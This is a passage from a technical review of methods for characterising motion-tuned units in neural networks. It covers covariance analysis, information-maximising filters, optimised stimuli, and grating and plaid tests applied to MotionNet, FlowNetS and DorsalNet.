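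Two-valued (black and white) noise would hide the difference between the columns. When every input is +1 or −1, its square is 1, and E_right equals 4 + 2y. An experimenter using it would therefore mistakenly infer leftward suppression in a unit that has none.

The analysis also can't distinguish eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues from mixtures of them. For example, if a unit adds the rectified outputs of a leftward and a rightward filter, its plain average looks like a flicker detector. The Hessian correctly shows that two patterns drive the unit, but their eigenvalues are equal, so the analysis may return two flickering patterns instead of the two moving ones. To find out which pair is right, the experimenter has to plot the unit's response against both filter outputs together and see which axes it uses.

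### Spike-triggered covariance

Physiologists usually apply this idea as spike-triggered covariance. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013) explain in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* that the method compares the variance of all inputs with the variance of those that accompanied a particular output, such as a spike. If a cell fires when a stimulus strongly matches a filter in either polarity, the stimuli that precede spikes vary more than usual along that filter, whereas they vary less if a match suppresses firing.

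Samengo and Gollisch prove that all irrelevant patterns share one eigenvalue if the noise is spherically symmetric. This baseline eigenvalue equals the noise variance when the noise is Gaussian. In other spherical noise it can shift, to about 0.8 times the variance in one of their examples, but the eigenvalues of the relevant filters still stand out from it. With limited data the baseline eigenvalues scatter, so the experimenter again needs a shuffle test, now on the extreme eigenvalues.

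A relevant filter can still go unnoticed if the firing rate rises exponentially with its output, because the Gaussian stimuli that trigger spikes then have a shifted mean but the usual variance. Adding the average of these stimuli to the set of filters solves this.

The sign of an eigenvalue can also depend on whether the average is subtracted first. In another of Samengo and Gollisch's examples, spikes required a high output from one filter and a large output of either sign from another. When they subtracted the average, the first filter had the smallest eigenvalue, because its output fell in a narrow range whenever a spike occurred. Without the subtraction, both filters had eigenvalues above the baseline. Both analyses gave the same eigenvectors.

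### The cost of pairs

The 2,048 inputs of a 16 × 16 pixel, 8-frame clip form about 2.1 million distinct pairs. Estimating the whole table of pairs accurately takes a similar number of clips, but finding a few filters takes far fewer. For a unit that squares the output of one filter, a table estimated from 204,800 noise clips would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the true table. Its leading eigenvector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the filter, because the errors are spread over thousands of patterns while the signal is concentrated in one. For units with a single filter, the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* reports that the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of inputs, not pairs.

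The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because each clip adds to millions of entries. Mano and Clark (2017), in *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance*, report that moving the calculation to a graphics processor made it more than 100 times faster.

Simpler stimuli reduce both requirements. If each frame consists of 16 vertical bars, an 8-frame clip has 128 inputs and 8,128 pairs. Limiting the clip to four frames leaves 2,016 pairs. Building each frame from ten fixed gratings with random amplitudes gives 80 inputs and 3,160 pairs over eight frames. But simpler stimuli also limit what the probe can find. Vertical bars can't reveal a preference for upward motion, and a four-frame clip can't reveal an effect that takes six frames to build up.

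### The recurrent motion model

Joukes and colleagues used covariance analysis to find what their motion network had learned. The network had 750 inputs along a line, 300 interconnected hidden units and 26 outputs, one for each recorded cell. They trained it on patterns moving at seven speeds, from 1 to 64 degrees per second. Every connection between hidden units had the same 13-millisecond delay, so the network could not rely on separate slow and fast pathways to detect motion.

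The two million noise stimuli for the output units were plenty for a plain average, but only about one for each of the 1.8 million pairs of inputs. The researchers used a variant of the covariance method that also uses the plain average and ranks filters by how much information they carry about the response.

For an example output unit, they kept 13 filters. Six were excitatory and tilted towards the preferred direction, six were suppressive and tilted the opposite way, and one was almost identical to the uninformative average. The tilted filters came in phase-shifted pairs, and light and dark versions of a pattern had similar effects, as in the motion energy model. But an ideal opponent energy detector needs only four filters, and its suppressive filters mirror its excitatory ones. In this unit, the extra filters responded to finer detail, and suppression covered a much broader range of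 speeds than excitation.

The plain average misses more for some hidden units than for others. Joukes and colleagues presented drifting stripes and measured how much each unit's response rose and fell with the stripes, relative to its mean response. By the usual criterion, 124 units followed the stripes, like simple cells in the visual cortex, and 176 responded more steadily, like complex cells. The more a unit followed the stripes, the more information its plain average contained (r = 0.78).

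The researchers warn that their analysis assumes a linear-nonlinear model, which they call "a considerable oversimplification" of both the brain area and the network. To test the effect of this assumption, they built such a model from each output unit's 13 filters and showed it moving patterns. Across the 26 cells, the full network accounted for 61% of the variation in direction selectivity and 84% of the variation in speed tuning, compared with 31% and 61% for the filter models.

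Adding more filters, up to 100, did not help. Letting the filters in each group of four interact did not help either when tested on the example unit. Joukes and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to interactions among three or more points, which the recurrent connections can produce as a pattern moves through successive steps.

The filters are also a poor guide to how the network is wired. They resemble those of a feedforward motion energy model, but the network is recurrent. The researchers used the weights to predict each hidden unit's preferred speed from its direct input and the input arriving one step later, but this simple method often gave the wrong direction for units of the complex type.

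### Methods that assume something else

Covariance analysis needs symmetric noise. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, removed this requirement with a method called maximally informative dimensions. For any candidate filter v, compute its output x = v · s for every clip. Then compare the distribution of x over all clips with its distribution over the clips that caused some event, such as a spike:

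I(v) = ∫ P(x | event) log₂ [P(x | event) / P(x)] dx.

If v is irrelevant and the inputs are independent, the two distributions are the same and I(v) is zero. The method searches for the filter that maximises I(v). If that filter leaves part of the total information unexplained, the method searches for two filters together, and so on. The event can be any discrete response, such as a network's choice of the label "leftward".

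Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on model cells that viewed 30 × 30 patches of natural photographs. For a cell with one filter and a threshold, the average corrected for correlations had a match of only 0.14 with the true filter, even when they used the exact firing rates to remove sampling noise. Maximising information gave a match of 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes. In a similar test with sound, recordings of English and Russian prose produced different averages but nearly identical maximally informative filters.

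A model complex cell, with two filters a quarter cycle apart, was harder. The best single filter captured about 60% of the information, but so did many randomly chosen filters, because natural images are strongly correlated. A filter can therefore score well on information even if it has little to do with the cell. Two filters searched for together captured about 90%, and the plane they defined matched the true one at 0.82.

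The method assumes that only a few filters matter, but the function that combines them can take any form. It has to estimate the joint distribution of the filter outputs, so the number of bins it needs rises steeply with the number of filters. With ten bins per filter, two filters need 100 bins, and the 13 from the recurrent motion model would need ten trillion. The search can also get stuck at a local peak, so Sharpee and colleagues used simulated annealing, which sometimes moves to a worse filter to escape.

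Subunit models are based on the assumption that a unit applies a nonlinear function to the output of each of several small filters, then adds the results. In the convolutional version, one filter repeats at every position, with a separate strength for each position. For the 16 × 16 pixel clip, a filter of 5 × 5 pixels and 8 frames has 200 weights and fits in 144 positions, so 200 weights and 144 strengths, or 344 numbers, replace 2.1 million pairs. Repeating one filter suits convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a layer.

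*Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* compared a convolutional model with a more flexible method that groups the stimuli preceding spikes into clusters, one for each subunit. For a retinal cell, the convolutional model predicted responses better when data were scarce, and clustering predicted them better with more data. This is presumably because the convolutional model treats subunits as exact copies of each other, and the retinal subunits weren't.

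Local spectral reverse correlation assumes that a unit's response depends only on the power at each frequency, not on its phase. An energy unit fits this assumption well because it responds equally at every phase. The experimenter places a window over part of each noise clip, computes the power at each frequency inside it, and averages these spectra weighted by the unit's response. Repeating this for other windows shows which frequencies drive the unit at each location.

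In *Mapping models of V1 and V2 selectivity with local spectral reverse correlation*, Oleskiw, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two-layer networks fitted to neurons in two early visual areas of the monkey. They presented thousands of still noise images with three brightness levels. The results were qualitatively similar to those from real neurons probed in the same way. For video, the window would also extend over time, and leftward and rightward motion would occupy different parts of the spectrum. A window of 8 × 8 pixels and 8 frames has 260 distinct power values, far fewer than its 130,816 pairs of pixel values. But because the method discards phase, it cannot distinguish a moving edge from any other moving pattern with the same power spectrum.

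### What pairs miss

Simple averaging misses the feature in a unit that computes a₁a₂b₂, the product of three inputs. If each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, multiplying the response by any one or two inputs leaves at least one input unpaired, so the plain average and the table of pairs contain only zeros. Testing triples would reveal the feature, but a clip with 2,048 inputs has about 1.4 billion triples, too many to test without narrowing the choice.

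*Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* narrows the search by modelling a fly's motion response with products from neighbouring points only. Two points over ten time steps have only 1,140 triples. Each three-point term multiplies the contrasts at one point at two moments by the contrast at its neighbour at one moment, then subtracts the mirror-image product. These terms change sign when contrast is inverted, so they let the model respond differently to light and dark edges, which the correlator's pair products cannot do. Stimuli designed to contain a chosen three-point correlation can also test directly for sensitivity to it.

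Tolerance to position creates a different difficulty. Suppose a unit squares the output of one small motion filter at each of 100 positions and adds the results. The table of pairs contains all the information needed to recover the filter, but it has up to 100 relevant eigenvectors. Each tends to spread across the whole region, and none has to look like the filter. A subunit model can recover the filter if the copies are identical, which they aren't if the unit also tolerates changes in size or orientation.

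Simple averaging can miss gain control, in which a unit adjusts its sensitivity to the surrounding contrast, because contrast barely changes between noise clips. For example, a unit might divide its filter's output by the overall contrast of the clip. In white noise with 2,048 inputs, this contrast varies by only about 1.6% from clip to clip, so the unit appears to divide by a constant. Repeating the probe at several contrasts would reveal the division.

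Covariance analysis works better when the noise strongly drives the suppressive signal. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* applied it to currents recorded from 13 cells at high and low contrast. Two filters combined through a joint nonlinear function predicted the currents almost as well as a model with explicit division. Testing the effects of context outside the probed region, or from before the clip began, would still require separate stimuli.

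### Optimised stimuli

Searching for the input that excites a unit most requires no assumption about how many points interact. When the weights are available, the search starts from noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that increases the response.

Li and Li (2025), in *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, optimised videos to activate units in three video networks, including the action-recognition networks I3D and C3D. Each video had 16 frames of 128 × 128 pixels and took 1,500 steps to optimise. Because the videos were hard to interpret, Li and Li approximated each one as a single still image warped differently in every frame, which separates the texture from its movement. For many units, the videos showed jittering patches of texture, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions. The movements were more complex for units in deeper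 layers.

Li and Li had no known answer to compare these results with and judged them by eye. The warping step also tends to describe changes as motion. It can darken a patch by moving a dark part of the still image into it, so a patch that only flickers can look like texture shifting back and forth. Playing the optimised video backwards, or freezing it, would test whether the unit's response depends on the movement.

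The result of a search can also depend on its settings. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues studied a network that receives both images and optical flow in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018). One unit appeared to respond to billiards. When they penalised rapid changes over time, the flow that most activated the unit showed round objects moving in straight lines. Without the penalty, it showed a pattern exploding in several directions. They interpret this difference as tolerance to different speeds and accelerations. Either result alone would have suggested a much narrower feature.

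A single best stimulus can't show which changes a unit tolerates. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, point out that a simple cell and a realistic complex cell each yield a single striped patch, although the complex cell responds almost as well to stripes at any phase. They therefore optimise a batch of images that all excite the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. For a model complex cell, this produced stripes evenly spread over all phases. In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, all 256 units tolerated more variation than units in the same network with random weights.

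These methods all use gradients. A black-box search has to estimate the gradient from responses. It can do this by adding random noise to the current stimulus many times, then averaging the noise samples, each weighted by the response it produced. For a clip with 2,048 inputs and a locally linear response, 200 queries give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.3, which is enough to make progress. Li and Li's colour videos have 786,432 inputs, so the same accuracy would take 76,800 queries per step, or about 115 million over 1,500 steps.

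Generative networks can make such a search more efficient. The search varies a short code, the generator turns each code into an image, and the search keeps only codes that raise the unit's response. But Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, warn that a face found this way may reflect the generator's bias toward faces rather than the unit's selectivity.

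Bladon and Bent therefore used gradients without a generator to search for the still images, each repeated for 64 frames, that most increased TRIBE v2's predictions for seven brain regions. TRIBE v2 predicts human brain activity, as measured by fMRI, from the internal responses of networks such as V-JEPA 2. For the middle temporal area, all five searches produced radial or diagonal streaks, like those in a long-exposure photograph of something moving. The best of these images had a predicted activity of 0.49, compared with −0.21 for random noise.

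The video contained no movement, so the streaks can't show that this output responds to motion. Streaks often accompany motion in ordinary footage, and motion areas in the human brain also respond to photographs that imply movement. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot tell a response to real motion from a response to implied motion without optimising changes over time.

A strong response doesn't show which ordinary feature drives the output either, because an optimised image can produce a stronger response than anything in natural footage. Their best image for a face-selective region had a predicted activity of 0.34, about four times that of the one face photograph they tried. A more direct test would compare the still streaks with moving dots that leave no streaks in any frame.

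## What do gratings and plaids reveal about networks trained on motion?

Noise probes and optimised clips yield a pattern that the experimenter still has to interpret. With drifting gratings, the experimenter asks narrower questions, such as which direction and speed a unit prefers, and gets the answers as numbers. A grating is a set of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave:

s(x, y, t) = cos(2π(f(x cos θ + y sin θ) − ωt) + φ).

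Here θ is the direction of drift, f the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, ω the temporal frequency in cycles per frame, and φ the starting phase. The stripes move at v = ω/f pixels per frame. If each light-dark cycle is 10 pixels wide and 0.2 cycles pass a point in each frame, the grating moves 2 pixels per frame.

### Mapping a unit with drifting gratings

To map a unit's tuning, the experimenter records its response to gratings at every combination of direction, spatial frequency and temporal frequency on a grid. Because the response may depend on where the stripes begin, the experimenter shows each grating at several starting phases and averages the responses. The peak of the map is the unit's preferred grating, and the fall-off around the peak shows how sharply the unit is tuned.

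Rideaux and Welchman tested MotionNet, a small network that classifies the velocity of sliding photographs, with 512 gratings that combined 8 directions, 8 spatial frequencies and 8 temporal frequencies. They used 32 phases of each grating, for a total of 16,384 clips. Each clip has 6,144 inputs, so reverse correlation would need about 57,000 noise clips to reach a match of 0.95 for a linear unit that sees the whole clip. The sweep needs fewer clips because it measures only three properties, and researchers still use it, as in the 2026 study of illusory motion mentioned earlier.

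A sweep gives misleading directions at temporal frequencies above 0.5 cycles per frame, because a grating that advances by 0.75 of a cycle per frame looks identical to one that moves back by 0.25. Short clips also blur the map, because a clip of T frames can't separate temporal frequencies that differ by much less than 1/T cycles per frame. For MotionNet's six frames, this limit is about 0.17 cycles per frame.

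A map of a unit's responses over both frequencies can show whether it prefers a speed or a rate of flicker. Two units might both respond best to the grating above, which has 10 pixels per cycle and moves at 2 pixels per frame. If the stripes are made twice as wide, a unit tuned to temporal frequency still prefers 0.2 cycles per frame, so its preferred speed rises to 4 pixels per frame. A unit tuned to speed still prefers 2 pixels per frame, so its preferred temporal frequency falls to 0.1 cycles per frame. On a plot of temporal frequency against spatial frequency, the first unit's responses form a peak aligned with the axes, while the second unit's form a ridge along the line ω = vf, through the origin.

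Physiologists call the first kind of tuning separable, because the response is a function of spatial frequency multiplied by a function of temporal frequency. A filter can have separable frequency tuning even if the filter itself is tilted in space and time, and therefore not separable.

### Component and pattern motion

A grating's motion is visible only at right angles to its stripes, because sliding the stripes along their own length changes nothing on the screen. The same ambiguity, known as the aperture problem, affects any unit whose receptive field covers only a short piece of a moving edge. A plaid removes the ambiguity by adding a second grating with a different orientation. Each grating fixes the speed at right angles to its own stripes, and only one velocity, called the intersection of constraints, satisfies both conditions. If two gratings drift at speed s in directions that are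 an angle α apart, the plaid moves in the direction midway between them at speed s/cos(α/2). This is 1.4 times the speed of the gratings for an angle of 90 degrees, 2 times for 120 degrees and 2.6 times for 135 degrees.

A unit may respond to a plaid whenever one of the gratings drifts in its preferred direction, or it may respond when the plaid as a whole does. Its responses to single gratings provide a prediction for each case. The pattern prediction is the grating curve itself, now plotted against the direction of the plaid. The component prediction is the sum of two copies of the grating curve, one shifted by +α/2 and the other by −α/2. For a narrowly tuned unit and a 120-degree plaid, the predictions look like this:

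| Direction of plaid, relative to preferred | 0° | ±30° | ±60° | ±90° | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern prediction | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component prediction | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The experimenter then correlates the unit's measured responses with both predictions. Because the predictions often resemble each other, a raw correlation with one may come partly from the other. The partial correlation corrects for this:

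R_p = (r_p − r_c r_cp) / √[(1 − r_c²)(1 − r_cp²)].

Here r_p is the correlation of the responses with the pattern prediction, r_c their correlation with the component prediction, and r_cp the correlation between the two predictions. Exchanging r_p and r_c gives the partial correlation for the component prediction, R_c. With r_p = 0.9, r_c = 0.6 and r_cp = 0.5, for example, R_p is 0.87 and R_c is 0.40. Rideaux and Welchman call a unit a pattern unit if R_p is significantly greater than both zero and R_c, and a component unit if R_c is significantly greater than both zero and R_p. They leave the rest unclassified.

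This measure works only if the unit's tuning is narrow enough. Suppose a unit's response to gratings follows 1 + cos θ. The component prediction is then 2 + 2 cos(α/2) cos θ, a scaled and raised version of the same curve. The two predictions therefore correlate perfectly, the measure's denominator is zero, and no plaid of this kind can tell them apart.

Rideaux and Welchman took the measure from physiological studies of monkeys. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area for vision, direction-selective cells respond to the motion of a plaid's component gratings. The middle temporal area, which receives much of its input from V1, contains both component and pattern cells.

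### MotionNet

MotionNet's task was to sort clips into 64 classes, one for each combination of 8 directions and 8 speeds between 0.8 and 3.8 pixels per frame. The 64,000 clips came from 200 photographs, with equal numbers for every class. The network has one layer of 128 filters, followed by one output unit for each class. It classified about 80% of new clips correctly, where chance is 1.6%. It scored about 50% on short pieces of an animated driving scene with moving objects, and 100% on gratings.

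The grating sweep showed that more first-layer units preferred horizontal or vertical movement than diagonal movement, although the network had seen all eight directions equally often. Rideaux and Welchman suspected that the cause was the training photographs, in which horizontal and vertical edges are common. When they trained new networks on the same photographs rotated by 45 degrees, more units preferred diagonal movement. Networks trained on round moving dots showed no bias toward particular directions, but stretching the dots along chosen axes produced one. An uneven spread of preferred directions in a trained network may therefore come from the edges and shapes in its training images, even if they moved equally often in every direction.

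The plaid test separated the two layers cleanly, with first-layer units following the motion of the component gratings and output units following the motion of the whole pattern. (The paper gives the angle between the gratings as 90 degrees in one place and 135 in another.) The output units' behavior is not very surprising, because each was trained to signal one velocity and so was very likely to become a pattern unit.

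Rideaux and Welchman (2021) removed this constraint in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*. Their second network has 64 filters in its first layer, a middle layer of 64 units that can take on any role, and two outputs that give horizontal and vertical velocity as continuous numbers. They trained ten copies, each on 24,000 clips. On new clips, the estimates correlated with the true velocities at 0.89 horizontally and 0.93 vertically.

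When tested with gratings and plaids moving in 16 directions, the first layer again had only component units, but the middle layer now had both component and pattern units, as the monkey's middle temporal area does. The middle layer's component units had narrower direction tuning than its pattern units for gratings, but broader tuning for plaids. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the network keeps component units because they give better estimates for simple moving edges.

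Rideaux and Welchman also mapped each unit's responses to 36 gratings, combining six spatial and six temporal frequencies. They fitted two smooth peaks to each map, one aligned with the axes (separable tuning) and one pointing at the origin (speed tuning), and compared the fits by partial correlation, as for plaids. Tuning was separable throughout the first layer and ranged continuously from separable to speed tuning in the middle layer. Units that followed the pattern in plaids also tended to be tuned to speed (r = 0.72 across 568 units). Earlier recordings from monkeys showed no such relationship, but Rideaux and Welchman note that those recordings covered only about half the range of speed tuning, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

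A first-layer unit's preferred direction was a poor guide to its effect on the next layer. When Rideaux and Welchman aligned MotionNet's weights by each unit's preferred direction, most of the average weights were negative, with peaks 90 degrees to either side of that direction rather than at it. A unit's preference predicted which output units it suppressed better than it predicted which ones it excited. The second network showed the same pattern. A grating sweep of the first layer would miss this because it measures only how the units respond to gratings, not how they affect the next layer.

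### Plaid errors, speed and contrast

MotionNet's velocity estimates for plaids followed the intersection of constraints when one grating moved up to twice as fast as the other. When one set of stripes stood still, the estimated direction ran parallel to those stripes, as the two constraints require. But when one grating had higher contrast, the estimate was biased towards that grating's direction, an error people also make.

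The size of the error also depended on the total contrast of the plaid. Rideaux and Welchman had not expected this, because the network contains no step that compresses or expands contrast. They traced the effect to rectification. At low contrast, weakly driven units receive too little input to bring their totals above zero, so only the units that best match the grating stay active. This narrows the population's response to each grating, and the stronger grating dominates the sum.

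Lowering the contrast of a grating moving at 2.5 pixels per frame also lowered MotionNet's estimate of its speed. People make the same error. A well-known explanation is that they have learned to expect slow movement, because most of the world is still, and rely more on that expectation when the evidence is weak, as it is at low contrast. Such an expectation can't explain MotionNet's errors, because the network was trained on equal numbers of fast and slow clips.

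The effect came from the constants that units add to their weighted inputs. At low contrast the inputs shrink while the constants stay the same, and the output units for slower speeds had higher constants (a correlation of −0.99 across the eight speeds). Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so a slowly moving photograph changes little during a clip, while a fast one brings in pixels that differ more. Across 5,000 clips, contrast measured over all pixels and frames was higher for faster movement, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.19).

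Rideaux and Welchman tested this explanation by training new networks. They first reversed the relationship between speed and contrast by raising the contrast of slow clips and lowering that of fast ones. Networks trained on these clips estimated low-contrast gratings to be faster. They then trained two other sets of networks without altering contrast, one on twice as many of the slowest clips as the fastest and the other on the opposite proportions. Both sets still estimated low-contrast gratings to be slower. Tests with gratings had revealed the error, but finding its cause required examining the weights and training new networks.

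A further experiment tested whether people make the error for the same reason. Eight people compared the speeds of two gratings. Lowering the contrast of one made it look slower. Making its speed fluctuate from frame to frame left people less certain than lowering its contrast did, but produced no significant perceived slowing. If people relied on a general expectation of slow movement, the less certain condition should have produced the larger error. The result supports a learned link between contrast and speed, but with only eight participants it can't rule out a small perceived slowing in the fluctuating condition.

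The second network made a different speed error with reverse-phi motion, in which the contrast of a moving pattern is inverted from one frame to the next. Five white dots moved and turned black between the first two frames, and then the screen stayed grey for four frames. Rideaux and Welchman found that the network overestimated the speed of small steps and underestimated that of large ones. Units in both layers also reversed their preferred direction, as cells in monkeys do.

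To explain this, they compared the activity of units tuned to the step's direction with that of units tuned to the opposite direction. For ordinary motion, the gap between the two groups widens as the step gets larger, and the output layer decodes a wider gap as higher speed. For reverse-phi motion, the relative gap is large for small steps and shrinks as they grow. A simulation with a single moving edge and four two-frame filters gave the same result, so the error doesn't depend on the details of the trained network. Some unpublished evidence suggests that people make similar errors.

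The network also underestimated the speed of ordinary dots at every step size, probably because it had been trained on six frames of continuous movement and the test clips contained only one step. Its absolute speed estimates for reverse-phi dots are therefore less informative than the difference between the two conditions.

### FlowNetS

De Jong and colleagues asked whether gratings could also describe the units of FlowNetS, a network that engineers designed to estimate optical flow. It is larger than MotionNet, which was built to be easy to study. They trained their version on FlyingChairs, a synthetic set of about 22,000 image pairs in which chairs shift, rotate and change size against photographs. They focused on the deepest layer of the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the images. A linear step converts the outputs of that layer's 1,024 units into a first, coarse map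 of the flow.

Their model of a unit is a Gabor filter, which is a drifting grating that fades out with distance from its centre in space and time:

g(x, y, t) = exp[−½(x′²/σ_x² + y′²/σ_y² + t²/σ_t²)] cos(2π(Fx′ − ωt) + φ),

where x′ runs along the direction of drift, y′ runs at right angles to it, and the three σ values set how quickly the filter fades. The predicted response multiplies the filter's output by a gain, adds a constant and sets negative totals to zero.

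The model has nine parameters, including gain and a constant, so a grid search over all of them would be impractical. De Jong and colleagues first swept gratings over direction, spatial and temporal frequency, and phase to find the peak response. Starting from that peak, they varied spatial frequency, direction and temporal frequency one at a time, then fitted the remaining five parameters to the three resulting curves. The error of a fit is the sum of its squared errors divided by the squared peak response.

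| Encoder layer | Units that responded | Mean fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 62 of 128 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 234 of 256 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 408 of 512 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 372 of 512 | 1.42 |
| 6 (deepest) | 592 of 1,024 | 1.65 |

Gabor filters were a good fit for most of the responding units in the deeper layers. In the deepest layer, the median unit's tuning covered 1.36 octaves of spatial frequency (one octave is a doubling) and 52 degrees of direction. Published values for macaque visual cortex are 1.4 octaves and 65 degrees. The median bandwidth for temporal frequency was 0.27 cycles per frame, more than half of the usable range from 0 to 0.5. FlowNetS takes only two frames as input, and de Jong and colleagues suggest that more frames would sharpen this tuning and improve its speed estimates.

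The sweep did not settle why most units preferred gratings in which each light or dark stripe was about 200 pixels wide. The chairs in the training set averaged 200 pixels, so the network may have learned the size of its usual objects. But each unit responds to a region 383 pixels across, and half of that is 192 pixels, so the preference could equally come from the architecture. Retraining with chairs of another size would distinguish the two explanations.

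The 432 silent units in the deepest layer may contribute nothing, or they may need a stimulus other than a drifting grating. Gratings can also give the wrong description of a unit that does respond. De Jong and colleagues calculated how ideal filters for other kinds of movement would behave in their sweep. A filter for dilation, in which the image expands or shrinks, gives the same smooth peaks as a filter for plain translation, because rectification hides the parts of its spectrum that would distinguish it. A rotation filter resembles a filter for stationary stripes. An occlusion filter, which responds where one surface slides behind another, looks like two Gabor filters added together, and some units in FlowNetS had such double peaks.

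De Jong and colleagues therefore ran two more sweeps, one with gratings that expanded or contracted and one with gratings that rotated. About 15% of the responding units preferred dilation to translation, and about 45% preferred rotation. The rotation figure may be too high, because stripes far from the centre of a rotating grating move very fast, and they suggest that this speed could have raised the responses. The first sweep had still produced a Gabor description for many of the units that preferred dilation or rotation.

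The team also examined how FlowNetS deals with the aperture problem, using diagonal bars that moved 64 pixels between frames. Near the middle of a large bar, a unit's receptive field contains no corner to show which way the bar is moving. The network filled in the motion from the ends of the bar towards its centre, but only for bars up to a certain size. Two other versions, with receptive fields of 255 and 191 pixels, began to fail at smaller bar sizes.

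### DorsalNet

Both of these networks were trained on labels for image motion itself. Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, asked whether motion tuning would also arise in a network trained to use motion for another purpose. They trained DorsalNet to infer a virtual walker's heading, speed and head rotation from first-person video of a simulated world. The training set was 39,645 clips of 10 frames, each 112 × 112 pixels, in which the walker travelled at up to 3 metres per second while turning its head.

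DorsalNet is named after the dorsal stream, the chain of visual areas in the primate brain that processes motion. The stream runs from V1 through the middle temporal area to the medial superior temporal area, which responds to the large flow patterns caused by the animal's own movement. Mineault and colleagues measured the pattern index in DorsalNet's first two layers and tuning for optical flow in the third. They report that the network learned motion representations similar to those of all three areas.

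The comparison networks indicate that the tuning depended on the choice of training video as well as the task. The action-recognition network I3D had first-layer filters selective for orientation but not for direction. So did a network trained on action clips by contrastive predictive coding, a method without labels in which the network learns to predict later parts of a video from earlier ones. Training with the same method on DorsalNet's simulated walks produced filters selective for both. Ordinary action clips contain plenty of movement, but a network can evidently do well on them with filters that don't distinguish its direction.

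Inspecting first-layer filters would miss any direction selectivity that arises in deeper layers of the action networks, but other evidence suggests that at least some of these networks lack it there too. Mineault and colleagues searched for the preferred stimuli of units in several layers of r3d_18, trained on the Kinetics-400 action videos, and report that the network did not learn motion-like representations. Networks trained on action recognition also failed to account for recordings from the dorsal stream.

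One test of how well DorsalNet and MotionNet match the brain is to predict the activity of single neurons from each network's units. For one set of neurons in the middle temporal area, DorsalNet's predictions had a normalised correlation of 0.37 or 0.38 with the recordings, depending on the fitting method, against 0.28 or 0.33 for MotionNet. In the medial superior temporal area, DorsalNet scored well above MotionNet with one method (0.47 against 0.36) and almost the same with the other (0.45 against 0.44). Each score is for a whole set of units, so a high score does not establish that any single unit has the same tuning as a neuron.

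Later work has produced better predictions. In *STSBench*, a large set of recordings from motion areas in monkeys, networks trained directly to predict the neurons' responses outperformed both features taken from a network trained on self-motion and a bank of hand-tuned Gabor filters. Learning to judge self-motion thus produces much of the tuning found in these areas, but probably not all of it.

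### Can a linear filter pass for a pattern unit?

A unit with a single linear filter and a threshold can pass the plaid test for pattern tuning if its filter is a round blob instead of a set of stripes. This affects all these comparisons, because physiologists take pattern tuning as a sign that a cell combines the motion of several components into the motion of the whole, which requires nonlinear steps in between.

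A filter can consist of a soft round spot that moves right over a few frames. Such a filter has no elongated parts, so it responds to gratings of every orientation, though more strongly when they drift rightward. With suitable weights, its linear response to a grating oscillates with amplitude 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the grating's direction of motion and rightward. If the unit responds only to the extent that this amplitude exceeds 1, its response to gratings is cos θ for directions within 90 degrees of rightward and zero for all others.

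Now show it a 120-degree plaid made of two gratings at half contrast. If the light stripes cross at the centre of the blob, the two linear responses are in step and their amplitudes add:

½[1 + cos(θ − 60°)] + ½[1 + cos(θ + 60°)] = 1 + ½ cos θ,

where θ is now the direction of the plaid. After the threshold, ½ cos θ remains.

| Direction from rightward | 0° | ±30° | ±60° | ±90° | ±120° | ±150° | 180° |
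|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to grating | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to plaid | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component prediction | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The plaid curve is exactly half the grating curve, so r_p and R_p are both 1. By this test the unit is a perfect pattern unit, although it only sums weighted pixels and applies a threshold. An elongated filter with the same threshold would respond to a narrow range of directions and produce the two peaks of a component unit.

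Reverse correlation can test whether the shape of a unit's filter explains why it responds as a pattern unit. The experimenter fits a linear-nonlinear model to the unit's responses to noise, then shows the model the same gratings and plaids. If the model is also classified as a pattern unit, the filter's shape is enough to explain the result. If it isn't, the unit must do something that a single filter can't.

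In *Truly pattern*, Matteucci and colleagues examined this question in rat visual cortex and concluded that a fraction of the cells combine motion signals nonlinearly. They also compared the rat cells with units in DorsalNet and found that the network's component and pattern units had properties consistent with those of the cells. DorsalNet's pattern tuning therefore resembles that of cells whose responses a linear explanation could not account for. This evidence about the network is indirect, but an experimenter could run the same test on its units.

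The linear-nonlinear model can fail even when a unit does not integrate components, because the plain average misses filters whose outputs the unit squares. For example, a unit that only squares and adds the outputs of two blob-shaped filters would seem to integrate components. A fairer comparison would use a model that includes the filters found by covariance analysis.

Inspecting MotionNet's weights is not enough to classify its units. Its pattern units add up the outputs of many component units with different preferred directions. If the component units were purely linear, their sum would be a single linear filter, and striped filters of many orientations can add up to a blob. The sum is more than a linear filter only because the first layer rectifies its outputs, and how much this matters has to be determined from the units' responses. Rideaux and Welchman classified the units using only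 their responses to gratings and plaids.

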